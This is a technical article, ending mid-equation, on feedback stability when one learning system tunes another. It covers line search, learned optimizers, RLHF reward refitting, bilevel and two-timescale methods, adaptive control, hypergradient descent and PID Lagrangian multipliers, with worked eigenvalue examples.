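# Stability of nested optimization: when learning systems tune other learning systems

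## What it means for one learning system to tune another

In nested optimization, one adaptive system adjusts how another one trains. The learner, or inner loop, is the system whose parameters change through training. The tuner, or outer loop, sets the learner's learning rate, update rule, reward, data or training recipe, and also adapts. Engineers have built such pairs since the 1950s, at first for aircraft autopilots, and machine learning now contains many of them. Their stability depends on whether a small disturbance dies out, stays small or grows as it passes from learner to tuner and back. Two systems that each behave well alone can fail when connected, because each one's changes alter what the other receives.

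### Four loops in current use

Training a neural network means changing its weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures its errors. Gradient descent moves the weights down the slope of the loss, and the learning rate sets how far they move. *Stepping on the Edge* (Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues, 2024) examines the line search, a classical method for tuning that rate automatically. At each step, the line search tries a fairly large rate, computes the loss that would result, and shrinks the rate until the loss falls by at least a small fixed fraction of what the slope predicts. The step then moves the weights to a point where the loss has a different slope and curvature, and the line search picks its next rate from measurements taken there.

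A neural network can also serve as the whole update rule. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) use a small network that computes the change to each of the learner's weights from features built from the current gradient and running statistics of past gradients. The user still chooses the step size. They trained this optimizer by having it train small image classifiers on 8-by-8-pixel images, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, and adjusted it every 50 steps based on the average loss its updates had produced. After 4.5 GPU-hours they froze it and applied it to other tasks, up to training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The full loop therefore exists only while the optimizer is being trained. Afterwards, the learner still affects the optimizer's running statistics but not its weights.

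In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the tuner is a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the cycle. The language model produces answers, human raters (or a larger model standing in for them) mark which of two they prefer, and the reward model learns to predict those preferences. The language model then trains to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This training changes the distribution of answers that the reward model has to score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting model's answers becomes an inconsistent estimate once the language model is updated, and proposes refitting it after every k updates. Refitting corrects the estimate but also creates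 a feedback loop, because the scores then depend on the language model they are used to train.

The newest tuners are AI agents that run fine-tuning jobs. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had ten hours on one GPU to improve a 4-billion-parameter model at writing Python functions. The agent measured a starting score of zero, then launched a training run on about 203,000 examples, which hit a time limit after nearly six hours. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the model scored 28.7%; it then trained again on up to 30,000 examples, and the score reached 37.3%. The agent's inputs were scores, error messages and a clock, and it changed the data, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) adds another level by generating similar tasks for training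 the agent's own underlying model.

These loops differ in whether they have an anchor, meaning data, a model or a measurement that the loop cannot change. The line search uses a loss whose definition never changes, and the agent is evaluated on a fixed test that the rules forbid it to alter or train on. A reward model refitted on each new policy's answers is anchored only by the human judgements behind it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) organise *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, their survey of 1,250 papers, around this distinction. They call improvement against a fixed external evaluator convergent, and improvement that also rewrites the evaluator "divergent in principle". This is a classification rather than a theorem, since a fixed evaluator does not guarantee convergence, as the simplest example below shows.

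### Two coupled updates

All four cases fit one description. Let x(t) stand for everything about the learner that carries over from one step to the next, meaning its weights and any memory its optimizer keeps. Let u(t) stand for the state of the tuner. Then

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t))

u(t+1) = G(u(t), x(t)).

F is a training step and G is an adjustment step. For the line search, u is a single number. For a learned optimizer or reward model, it is all of a network's parameters, and for the agent, it is a recipe together with a written history of what has happened so far. The agent's G is a language model choosing what to try next, so the equations describe how the two systems are connected, but nobody can differentiate them.

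Feedback requires both arrows, from learner to tuner and from tuner to learner. A learning-rate schedule fixed in advance changes u with time but never reads x, which control engineers call open-loop operation. A frozen reward model leaves u constant. In both cases, a disturbance in the learner cannot return to it through the tuner's adaptation. Other work describes the same structure in different terms. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines a nested system as ordered levels of optimization problems, each with its own objective, data and parameters and each solved by gradient descent. That definition would exclude the agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes inner and outer learning loops and a moving-target problem, in which the levels interfere and learning stops.

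The theory is cleanest when the learner always finishes before the tuner moves. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Hypergradient Descent*, give the standard bilevel form: choose v to minimize

Φ(v) = f(v, θ*(v)), where θ*(v) minimizes ℓ(v, θ) over θ.

Here v is what the tuner sets, ℓ is the inner loss and f is the outer objective. In a typical use, v is the strength of a penalty on large weights, ℓ is the training loss including that penalty, and f is the error on separate validation data. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that without separate validation data, the outer level would pick settings that overfit the training loss.

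In this ideal case the learner's final state depends only on v, so x drops out of the two equations and one update remains, gradient descent on Φ, using a derivative called the hypergradient. In practice, inner training rarely runs to an exact solution, and many methods, including the algorithm of Kong and colleagues, start each inner run where the previous one stopped. The learner's final state then also depends on where it started, so x has to stay in the equations. Single-loop methods go further and update both variables together. The convergence proofs also assume that the inner loss is strongly convex, which the loss of a deep network is not. A strongly convex loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum, and that minimum moves smoothly with v.

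### The eigenvalue test

The basic test of stability needs only one weight. Take the loss L(x) = ½λx², a parabola with curvature λ and its minimum at zero. Its slope at x is λx, so a gradient step with learning rate η gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηλx(t) = (1 − ηλ) x(t).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so ηλ must lie between 0 and 2. Above 2, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. This happens even though the objective is fixed and each step goes in the right direction, because the step is too long for the curvature.

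With many weights, each principal direction of curvature behaves like a separate parabola, and the steepest one determines whether training is stable. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate η of 0.09, each step multiplies the errors in the two directions by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink toward zero. At 0.11 the multipliers are −1.2 and 0.89, so the error in the steep direction grows about 38-fold in twenty steps while the other still shrinks. The largest curvature, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, is called the sharpness, and plain gradient descent is stable only if the sharpness stays below 2/η. With Polyak momentum, which adds a share β of the previous step to the current one, the limit becomes (2 + 2β)/η, or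 3.8/η at the common setting β = 0.9. A tuner that changes the update rule therefore changes the limit as well as the learner's distance from it.

The same test applies to a nested loop, with learner and tuner taken together. Suppose the pair has a resting point, where neither F nor G would change anything. Near that point, each step approximately multiplies a small disturbance by a fixed matrix, the Jacobian. Its diagonal blocks describe each system alone, and its off-diagonal blocks describe how much each system disturbs the other. A real eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales a disturbance in a particular direction without rotating it, while a complex eigenvalue means rotation as well as scaling. If every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1, small disturbances die out. If any has absolute value above 1, some disturbance grows. If the largest absolute value is exactly 1,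 the linear approximation is not enough to determine whether the resting point is stable.

Here is a pair in which each system, left alone, removes a tenth of any disturbance per step:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + 0.5 u(t)

u(t+1) = −0.5 x(t) + 0.9 u(t).

The matrix has rows (0.9, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.9), and its eigenvalues are 0.9 ± 0.5i, with absolute value √1.06, or about 1.03. The pair therefore spirals outward, completing a turn about every twelve steps and growing eighteenfold in a hundred steps. The tuner responds in the right direction, since u falls when x is too high, and a lower u brings x down. But the correction arrives late and is still pushing x down after x has passed zero.

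Slowing the tuner stabilizes this particular pair. If the tuner makes only half its intended change at each step, the absolute value drops to 0.99 and the spiral turns inward. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) describes a related effect for two gradient learners with opposed objectives, where some equilibria are unstable at certain ratios of the two learning speeds and the rotation fades as the ratio grows.

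However, slowing the tuner does not always make the system stable. If the rows are instead (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5), each system pushes the other in the direction of its own deviation. Each would halve its errors at every step on its own, but the coupled system has eigenvalues 1.3 and −0.3, so errors grow by 30% a step. A slower tuner only delays this growth, and the ideal bilevel case would fail too, because even a learner that has fully settled at x = 1.6u drives u farther from zero.

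When the two diagonal entries are equal, as in both examples, the eigenvalues are that entry plus or minus the square root of the product of the two cross-terms. Coupling can therefore make the pair unstable only if each system affects the other, because when either cross-term is zero, both eigenvalues equal the diagonal entry and the pair is exactly as stable as its parts.

### Kinds of good and bad behaviour

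A loop converges when the learner and the tuner settle to a resting point. It is bounded when its signals stay within a finite limit. Boundedness is weaker than convergence because a bounded loop may oscillate forever. A loop diverges when its signals grow without limit.

Ordinary neural-network training shows why boundedness needs a separate term. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network at a learning rate of 0.01, where the sharpness threshold, 2/η, is 200. Once sharpness rose past 200, the weights began to swing along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as the parabola predicts. After about 215 steps the loss spiked. Training did not diverge, however. Sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold while the loss fell unevenly over the long run. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, attribute this to a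 term that the parabola omits. Large swings along the steepest direction push the weights toward regions of lower curvature, sharpness drops below the threshold, and the swings shrink. Their derivation is informal, but it predicts the smoothed path of real training runs with high numerical accuracy, and *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) has since derived the same averaged path as a formal limit of gradient descent. The eigenvalue test therefore correctly predicts when the swings begin, but it cannot predict how large they become, because that depends on curvature farther away.

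A loop can also pass the eigenvalue test and still go through temporary instability, a period in which signals grow very large before the loop settles. Suppose the tuner does not respond to the learner, but the learner responds strongly to the tuner, so that the matrix has rows (0.9, 10) and (0, 0.9). Both eigenvalues are 0.9, yet a disturbance of size 1 in the tuner produces a deviation of almost 39 in the learner within nine steps, which fades to 0.03 by step 100. This growth is harmless in a linear system if one can wait, but in a real system a deviation of 39 may push the learner outside the range where the matrix describes it fairly well.

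Parameter drift is harder to detect. Suppose the data determine only the sum of two parameters. Their difference can then change without affecting the error, and the eigenvalue in that direction is exactly 1, so deviations do not shrink. A steady bias of 0.001 per step, from rounding or noise, moves the difference by 10 in ten thousand steps while every error measurement looks normal. Such drift can end in a sudden instability, after which the loop recovers and the drift starts again, a cycle called bursting.

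None of these terms measures quality. A reward model and a policy can converge perfectly well on answers that people dislike.

### The vocabulary of adaptive control

Control engineers met these problems decades before machine learning researchers did. They call the system being controlled, such as an aircraft, the plant. The controller is the rule that turns measurements into commands, such as how far to move the elevator when the nose is too low. An ordinary controller has fixed settings, but high-performance aircraft respond very differently at different speeds and altitudes, so engineers in the 1950s wanted settings that would adjust in flight. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings as it runs, often using an identifier, an algorithm that estimates the plant's unknown properties from its inputs and outputs.

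*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes the first well-known scheme, the MIT rule of 1958. An inner loop of ordinary feedback flies the aircraft. An outer loop compares the aircraft's output with that of a reference model and changes the controller's setting θ in proportion to −e∇e, where e is the gap between the two outputs and ∇e is the gap's derivative with respect to θ. This is gradient descent on the squared error, carried out while the plant is running. It could become unstable, especially with enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting, as in the spiralling pair above. Over the next two decades, researchers responded by designing update rules backwards from a stability proof. By the early 1980s it was clear that those rules could also fail under bounded disturbances or unmodeled dynamics, which are plant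 behaviours that the designer's model leaves out.

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews this record and concludes that practitioners had good reason for their distrust. He points out that a model identified while one controller is running is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so the adaptive algorithm may cause instability when it uses that model to change the controller. A reward model fitted to one policy's answers has a similar weakness once the policy changes. This is an analogy, since one case concerns physical dynamics and the other a statistical estimate.

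Anderson also distinguishes three timescales: how quickly the closed loop settles under a fixed controller, how quickly identification changes the parameter estimates, and how quickly the plant itself varies. On a long flight, the aircraft might settle in seconds, the estimates might change over minutes, and burning fuel might change the aircraft over hours. When the timescales are this far apart, an engineer can analyse each process as if the faster ones had finished and the slower ones stood still.

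In machine learning, the corresponding speeds are how fast the learner trains with the tuner held fixed, how fast the tuner makes adjustments, and how fast the learner's own properties change. The third is often hard to separate from the first because training itself changes how the learner responds. When Cohen and colleagues trained one network with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. By the 2/η test, the largest stable learning rate therefore fell about 350-fold during a single run, even though the task stayed the same.

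### How far the two fields match

The case for borrowing from control theory is that an adaptive controller is already a learner inside a loop, and its designers had to prove results about the whole loop. The update rules in adaptive control and machine learning are also similar. In *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019) note that the rules in both fields adjust parameters against the gradient of an error, and then match the modifications that each field added.

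| Purpose | Adaptive control | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep parameters from growing | Leakage: subtract a multiple of the parameter at each update | Penalty on squared weights |
| Avoid fitting noise | Dead zone: no update while the error is below a noise level | Early stopping when validation loss starts to rise |
| Stay in a known region | Projection onto that region | Projected gradient descent |
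| Fit the step to the signal | Gain that varies with the incoming signals | Step sizes scaled by past gradients, as in AdaGrad and Adam |

Some rows are closer matches than others. Leakage toward zero and the squared-weight penalty are the same formula. A dead zone and early stopping share a purpose, but a dead zone lets adaptation resume when the error grows again, whereas early stopping normally ends the run.

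Two update rules can share a formula without the same stability proof applying to both. Gaudio and colleagues distinguish cases where a wrong parameter affects the measured error immediately from cases where its effect first passes through a dynamic system. In the second case, gradient-like rules are known to be stable only for certain classes of dynamic system, roughly those that never delay a signal by more than a quarter of a cycle. A tuner in a nested loop usually faces the second case, because its choices affect the error it measures through the learner's training. No one has established whether the training of deep networks in general belongs to one of these classes.

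Other differences are more fundamental. Much of the classical theory covers plants that are linear, or whose unknown parameters enter linearly, with only a few parameters to identify. Neural networks are nonlinear and have millions or billions of weights, far more than incoming data can normally determine individually. This is not necessarily a problem, because an adaptive controller can track its target well even when its parameter estimates are wrong. The fields also differ in how well they tolerate failure. Operators can restart a crashed training run from a saved copy, losing some computing time, but they cannot do the same with a failed autopilot.

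Stability theorems mostly concern behavior as time goes to infinity, but training runs end. Over ten thousand steps, a formally unstable loop with an eigenvalue of 1.0001 multiplies a disturbance by only 2.7, while a formally stable loop with an eigenvalue of 0.9999 still retains 37% of it.

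## Tuning as fast as the learner learns

Halving the tuner's steps stabilized the spiralling pair in the previous section. How slow a tuner has to be depends on how long its adjustments take to show up in the error it measures. For the MIT rule with a simple plant, a hand calculation gives the exact limit on the tuner's speed.

### One unknown gain

Anderson calls the MIT rule's failure "unpredictable". In the rule's simplest case, the engineer knows how the plant responds over time but not how strongly. The plant's output y obeys

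y″ + ay′ + by = k_p θ r,

where r is the reference input, θ is the controller's adjustable gain, a and b are known positive constants and k_p is the plant's unknown positive gain. In control notation this plant is 1/(s² + as + b) times k_p. A reference model with the same a and b, but a chosen gain k_m, produces the desired output y_m. The right setting is θ = k_m/k_p. The MIT rule here takes the form θ′ = −γ e y_m, where e = y − y_m and γ is the adaptation gain.

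Now hold the input at a constant value R, so that y_m settles at k_m R/b. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives e″ + ae′ + be = (k_p θ − k_m)R. Differentiating once more brings in θ′, and substituting the MIT rule for it leaves an equation in e alone. Its solutions are built from exponentials exp(st), where s solves

s³ + as² + bs + G = 0, with G = γ k_p k_m R²/b.

The error decays to zero only if every root has a negative real part. By the Routh–Hurwitz test, a standard check on the coefficients, this holds exactly when G lies between 0 and ab.

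With a = 2 and b = 1, the limit on G is 2. At G = 0.6 the error swings, but the swings shrink to about an eighth of their size with each cycle. Doubling the input, with the same plant and rule, quadruples G to 2.4, and the swings grow by about a quarter per cycle. The failure is hard to predict because G contains the square of the input, which depends on the pilot's commands, and the gain k_p, which the engineer does not know.

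The loop becomes unstable because its corrections arrive late. When the error oscillates at angular frequency √b, the plant's output lags its input by a quarter of a cycle. The gain θ accumulates past errors, which adds another quarter-cycle lag, so the correction arrives half a cycle late and adds to the error instead of reducing it. Each pass around the loop multiplies the oscillation by G/(ab), so it grows once G exceeds ab.

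### Why slow adaptation helps

If γ is very small, θ hardly moves while the plant settles, and one can work out the error as though θ were fixed. Let w be the response of 1/(s² + as + b) to the input. Then e is (k_p θ − k_m)w and y_m is k_m w, so the rule becomes approximately

θ′ = −γ k_m (k_p θ − k_m) w².

Replacing w² with its average over time gives a simple equation in which θ moves toward k_m/k_p for any input that keeps w from vanishing. Averaging theory justifies this approximation by showing that if the averaged equation has an exponentially stable resting point, the real loop stays close to that point for every sufficiently small γ, provided it starts near enough.

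The condition "sufficiently small" matters because the averaged equation does not show where stability ends. For a constant input, its single root is −G/b, which is stable however large G becomes, because averaging removes the lag and, with it, the limit ab. In the example above, the averaged equation is accurate at G = 0.02, where the error in θ takes roughly 50 units of time to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7) and the plant settles in a few. At G = 2.4 the equation still predicts convergence, but the loop diverges.

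The argument also relies on w² being positive, which holds because the error and the model output contain the same response w. If the designer has the plant's dynamics wrong, w² is replaced by a product of two different signals, whose average can be negative. Tuning more slowly will not help in that case, which a later section covers.

### Step sizes for two noisy loops

Training algorithms move in discrete steps and measure their errors with noise. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed such pairs through a related differential equation. In the notation of the previous section, with x for the learner and u for the tuner, the updates are

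x(t+1) = x(t) + p(t) [h(x(t), u(t)) + noise]

u(t+1) = u(t) + q(t) [g(x(t), u(t)) + noise].

Each loop's step sizes must sum to infinity, so that neither loop stalls, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise averages out. The ratio of the tuner's step size to the learner's, q(t)/p(t), must also go to zero. For example, p(t) = t^(−0.6) and q(t) = 1/t meet these conditions, and after 100,000 steps the tuner's step size is a hundredth of the learner's.

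The functions h and g must also be Lipschitz, meaning that their outputs change at most in proportion to changes in their inputs. The noise must average zero given the past, with a variance that grows no faster than the squared size of x and u. The differential equation x′ = h(x, u), with u held fixed, must carry the learner from any start to a single resting point λ(u), which must be a Lipschitz function of u. The equation u′ = g(λ(u), u), which keeps the learner always at that point, must carry the tuner from any start to a single resting point u*. If these conditions hold and x and u stay bounded, then with probability 1, x converges to λ(u*) and u converges to u*.

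That last condition, boundedness, matters most for stability. It is an assumption here and needs a separate argument about how the updates behave far from the resting point.

In practice, few people let the tuner become infinitely slower than the learner. Single-loop bilevel methods take one inner step for every outer step, often with fixed step sizes, and recent proofs show how far apart these have to be. The answer depends on the condition number κ = L/μ, where L bounds how fast the gradients change and μ is the smallest curvature of the inner loss. Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Analysis of Single-Loop Methods for Bilevel Optimization*, treat the case without noise. With an inner step size of 1/L, they bound d, the learner's distance from the inner minimum, by

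d(t+1) ≤ (1 − 1/κ) d(t) + κ m(t),

where m(t) is the size of the tuner's latest move. Each inner step removes at least a fraction 1/κ of the distance, and each outer move can shift the minimum by up to κ times its own length. If the tuner keeps making moves of size m, the bound on the learner's distance therefore settles at κ²m. At κ = 10, that is a hundred times the tuner's step.

This lag causes errors in the hypergradient, which determines the tuner's next step. To control this feedback, the proof uses an outer step size of order κ⁻⁵ for implicit differentiation, which estimates the hypergradient by gradually solving a linear system alongside the training. At κ = 10, the inner and outer step sizes differ by about five orders of magnitude, ignoring constants. This condition is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. An earlier analysis of the same algorithm required κ⁻⁶,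 so part of the separation comes from the proof technique rather than the feedback loop.

The alternative is to differentiate directly through the single inner step. The proof then allows a larger outer step, of order κ⁻³, but the estimate misses most of the effect that the tuner's choice has on fully trained weights. In the worst case the loop is stable but settles in the wrong place, and the squared hypergradient never falls below a constant times κ², however long the loop runs. Zhou and colleagues illustrated this by learning weights for training images of handwritten digits, 20% of which had wrong labels. The validation loss dropped quickly and then stayed near 0.65.

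Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) study noisy gradients in *On the Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Approximate Implicit Differentiation*. They set the outer step to a small constant times κ⁻⁴ times the inner step. This ratio stays fixed during the run, unlike in the two-timescale theorem, although both steps must be smaller for longer runs. The number of gradient evaluations needed grows as κ¹⁴. Their theorem again assumes part of the stability, namely that the learner's root-mean-square distance from the moving minimum stays below a finite limit.

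Both analyses require strong convexity, which deep networks lack, and the analysis of the noisy case requires it for every sample. Without strong convexity, μ is not positive and the formulas give no allowable step size.

A designer can also separate the loops by letting the learner do more work between outer steps. In *Bilevel Learning via Strategically Inexact Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Salehi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) run the inner solver until it reaches a set accuracy, which they tighten in proportion to k^(−1/4) at outer step k. Strong convexity lets them check that accuracy during the run, because the distance to the minimum is at most the size of the gradient divided by μ. They tuned image denoising and inpainting models this way and compared the method with four single-loop methods using the same amount of computation. The scheduled method gave the best test images, and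 the accuracy schedule mattered more than the choice of outer step sizes. These results come from convex imaging problems, where this accuracy check is available.

### Hypergradient descent on the learning rate

Hypergradient descent does without any separation. It adjusts the learning rate α after every training step, using the derivative of the new loss with respect to α. Since the step moves x(k) to x(k+1) = x(k) − α(k)∇f(x(k)), that derivative is minus the inner product of the new gradient and the old one. Dividing by the squared length of the old gradient gives the usual rule:

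α(k+1) = α(k) + η ⟨∇f(x(k+1)), ∇f(x(k))⟩ / ‖∇f(x(k))‖².

The step size α rises when successive gradients point the same way, because the step was too short, and falls when they oppose each other, because the step overshot.

On f(x) = x²/2 the gradient is x itself, and the new gradient is 1 − α(k) times the old one. The rule becomes

α(k+1) = α(k) + η(1 − α(k)).

The position x cancels out, and each step closes a fraction η of the remaining gap between α and its ideal value of 1. The loop does very well on the eigenvalue test, because its eigenvalues near the resting point are 0 and 1 − η.

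If α starts at 10 and η = 0.1, the gap α − 1 is 9 × 0.9^k after k updates, and each training step multiplies |x| by that gap. The multiplier stays above 1 for 21 steps, during which |x| grows to about 2.7 × 10¹⁰ times its starting value and the loss to about 7 × 10²⁰ times. The multiplier then drops below 1 and keeps falling. By step 43, |x| is below its starting value, and by step 60 it is about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ of that value.

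Chu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, found the same pattern on a small quadratic problem. When they replaced the single rate with a matrix of step sizes, the objective climbed as high as 10³⁰ before converging quickly. Users had long reported that the method was unstable, and they argue that most users would have stopped the run during the climb and never seen the recovery.

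Their explanation comes from online learning, the theory of making repeated choices against a changing loss. At each step they score a step-size matrix P by

[f(x − P∇f(x)) − f(x)] / ‖∇f(x)‖²,

the change in the objective per unit of squared gradient, so that lower is better. Hypergradient descent turns out to be ordinary gradient descent on this score. If f is convex, with gradients that change at a rate of at most L, and if P stays in a convex set of diameter D, a standard result limits the regret. The regret is the total score of the matrices used, minus the total score of the best single matrix chosen in hindsight. After K steps it is at most D(LD + 1)√K. Because this grows more slowly than K, the average penalty for having to learn P goes to zero.

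The final error is then at most a constant divided by K(γ* − regret/K), where γ* is the average progress of the best fixed matrix and is at least 1/(2L). This bound is informative only once γ* exceeds the average regret. If the permitted step sizes span ten times 1/L, the guaranteed value of γ* exceeds the bound on average regret only after a warm-up of 48,400 steps. Real warm-ups can be far shorter because both values are worst-case bounds, but the theorem does not limit how far the error can rise during a warm-up.

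Chu and colleagues remove the climb with a null step. If the proposed move would not lower the objective, x stays where it is, but the tuner still updates from the rejected trial. In the one-variable example, x would stay still for 21 steps while α fell from 10 to about 2, and then converge as before. The warm-up is therefore no shorter, and each step needs one extra evaluation of the objective. The convergence theorem covers this safeguarded version. To shorten the warm-up, they replace the tuner's plain gradient descent with AdaGrad, which scales each adjustment by past gradients.

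The resulting method, with momentum added, did well where the theory applies. Given 1,000 gradient evaluations per problem, it solved 32 of 33 support vector machine problems and 21 of 33 logistic regression problems. Adam solved 26 and 11, and plain gradient descent solved 5 and 2. However, the tuner had its own settings, and 20 combinations of them were searched.

A null step also needs an objective that the loop can evaluate reliably. A loss computed on a small random batch can rise by chance after a good step or fall after a bad one. *Online Learning-guided Learning Rate Adaptation via Gradient Alignment* (2025) notes that these guarantees cover only convex problems without noise. *Stochastic Gradient Methods with Online Scaling* (2026) has since adapted the approach to noisy gradients, with computation per step similar to Adam's.

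### A penalty that arrives late

In constrained training, the tuner sets how heavily the learner is penalized for breaking a rule. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained simulated robots to reach goals while touching few hazards. The policy maximizes J − λC, where J is the expected reward, C measures expected contact with hazards, and λ is the penalty weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier. After each policy update, the tuner adds K_I(C − d) to λ, where K_I is the step size and d is the permitted level of C, keeping λ at or above zero.

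The multiplier λ is thus a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the limit. By then λ is too high, so the cost keeps falling. λ then starts to fall, and eventually the cost rises above the limit again. In one run with a four-legged robot, the cost and multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle out of phase throughout training. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most of their test environments.

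A one-variable version shows what can be done about it. Let x be the amount by which the learner violates the constraint, c the curvature of its loss and m the rate at which the multiplier adapts. In continuous time,

x″ + cx′ + mx = 0,

which is the equation of a damped spring. It oscillates whenever m exceeds c²/4. With c = 0.2 and m = 0.25, each cycle leaves 28% of the one before. Making the multiplier 25 times slower stops the oscillation, and errors then decay at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. Alternatively, the tuner can add a proportional term, which makes λ depend on the current violation as well as on the accumulated sum. This term raises the damping from c to c + k, where k is its strength. With k = 0.8 the oscillation also stops, and errors decay at 0.5, five times faster than with the slow multiplier.

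The robot results partly supported this. At moderate settings, proportional control reduced most cost oscillations to the level of the noise while rewards stayed high. A derivative term, which raises λ as soon as the cost starts to increase, removed the remaining overshoot. The effect of speed was less simple than in the spring equation. Raising K_I alone made the oscillations smaller and shorter until they vanished, but the noisy cost estimates then made the multiplier swing between its extremes, and the robots earned less reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations and one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overcautious.

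Later results have been mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the three-term controller and the plain multiplier on its own tasks, even after substantial tuning. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) smooths the proportional term with a moving average of past violations. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) supplied the missing theory by proving that, for equality constraints, proportional-integral control moves the learner through exactly the same points as the augmented Lagrangian method, a 1969 technique that adds a squared penalty for violations to the learner's loss.

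The equivalence guarantees that the loop converges to a regular solution at an exponential rate if it starts close enough and has suitable settings. The equivalence holds only when the learner takes a single gradient step per multiplier update. It also explains the drawback of damping. A squared penalty adds curvature to the learner's loss, so a strong proportional term makes the problem badly conditioned and lowers the largest learning rate at which the learner is stable.

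The extra terms also add settings to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) notes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that good values rarely carry over between tasks. Their tuner uses recent costs to estimate how the policy's behaviour is drifting, and cancels the estimated drift before it causes a violation. It also sets the initial limit at the policy's current cost and tightens it gradually. On standard benchmarks it reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%. Its stability condition requires the estimator to run at a minimum speed, calculated from bounds on how strongly the drift depends on the cost and its rate of change. For a neural policy in training, those bounds are guesses. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adjusts the squared penalty during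 training, so that a violation affects the policy before the multiplier has caught up.

### What separation costs

When the best setting keeps moving, a slow tuner lags behind it. If the best setting moves by v per step and the tuner closes a fraction ε of the gap each time, the gap settles at about v/ε, so a tuner ten times slower lags ten times farther behind. The previous section described a 350-fold fall in the largest stable learning rate. A tuner that can lower the learning rate by only 0.1% per step would need almost 5,900 steps to follow that fall. If rising sharpness lowered the limit faster than the tuner could follow, the learning rate would be above the limit for part of the run.

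Separation can also delay convergence. Stooke and colleagues point out that convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning had relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy can break the constraint over many updates before the penalty takes full effect. If a robot can wear out or damage its surroundings, those violations cause the harm the constraint was meant to prevent.

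In hypergradient descent on x²/2, starting again from α = 10, a fast tuner with η = 0.5 lets |x| grow for only 4 steps, to about 100 times its starting value. With η = 0.01, ten times slower than in the earlier example, |x| grows for 219 steps, by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁵. Both runs pass the eigenvalue test and converge in exact arithmetic. In single precision, where the largest number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, the slower run overflows long before its learning rate becomes safe. The tuner can also be too fast, since on a parabola of curvature λ the learning rate itself diverges once ηλ exceeds 2.

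## Drift and bursts when the data carry too little information

A loop's parameters can drift even when tuning is slow, and the drift can continue while every measured error looks good. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* lists drift as one of five ways an adaptive controller can fail, separately from adapting too fast.

### A gain that can only rise

Take a plant whose output y obeys y′ = ay + u + d, where u is the control input, d is a constant disturbance and a is an unknown positive number. Without control, y grows exponentially. The feedback u = −ky prevents this if k exceeds a. Since the designer does not know a, a simple tuner raises k whenever y is not zero:

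k′ = γy².

Without a disturbance, this works. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, prove that y goes to zero and k levels off at a finite value. With a disturbance, the loop becomes y′ = −(k − a)y + d, and for slowly changing k the output settles near d/(k − a), which is never zero. Substituting that value into the tuner's rule gives k′ = γd²/(k − a)², and therefore

(k − a)³ = (k(0) − a)³ + 3γd²t.

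So k − a grows like the cube root of time, without limit, while y shrinks. Berger and colleagues give an exact example with a = 0 and a disturbance that tends to 3. In that example, y = (1 + t)^(−1/3) and k = 3(1 + t)^(1/3) − 3, which agrees with the formula.

With a = d = γ = 1 and k(0) = 2, the gain rises from about 7.7 at t = 100 to about 15.4 at t = 1,000, while the output falls from 0.15 to 0.07, so the controller is still improving when judged by its error.

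Now suppose the command reaches the plant through two small lags of 0.1 time units each, which the designer neglected. For a fixed k, the loop's exponents solve

s³ + 19s² + 80s + 100(k − 1) = 0,

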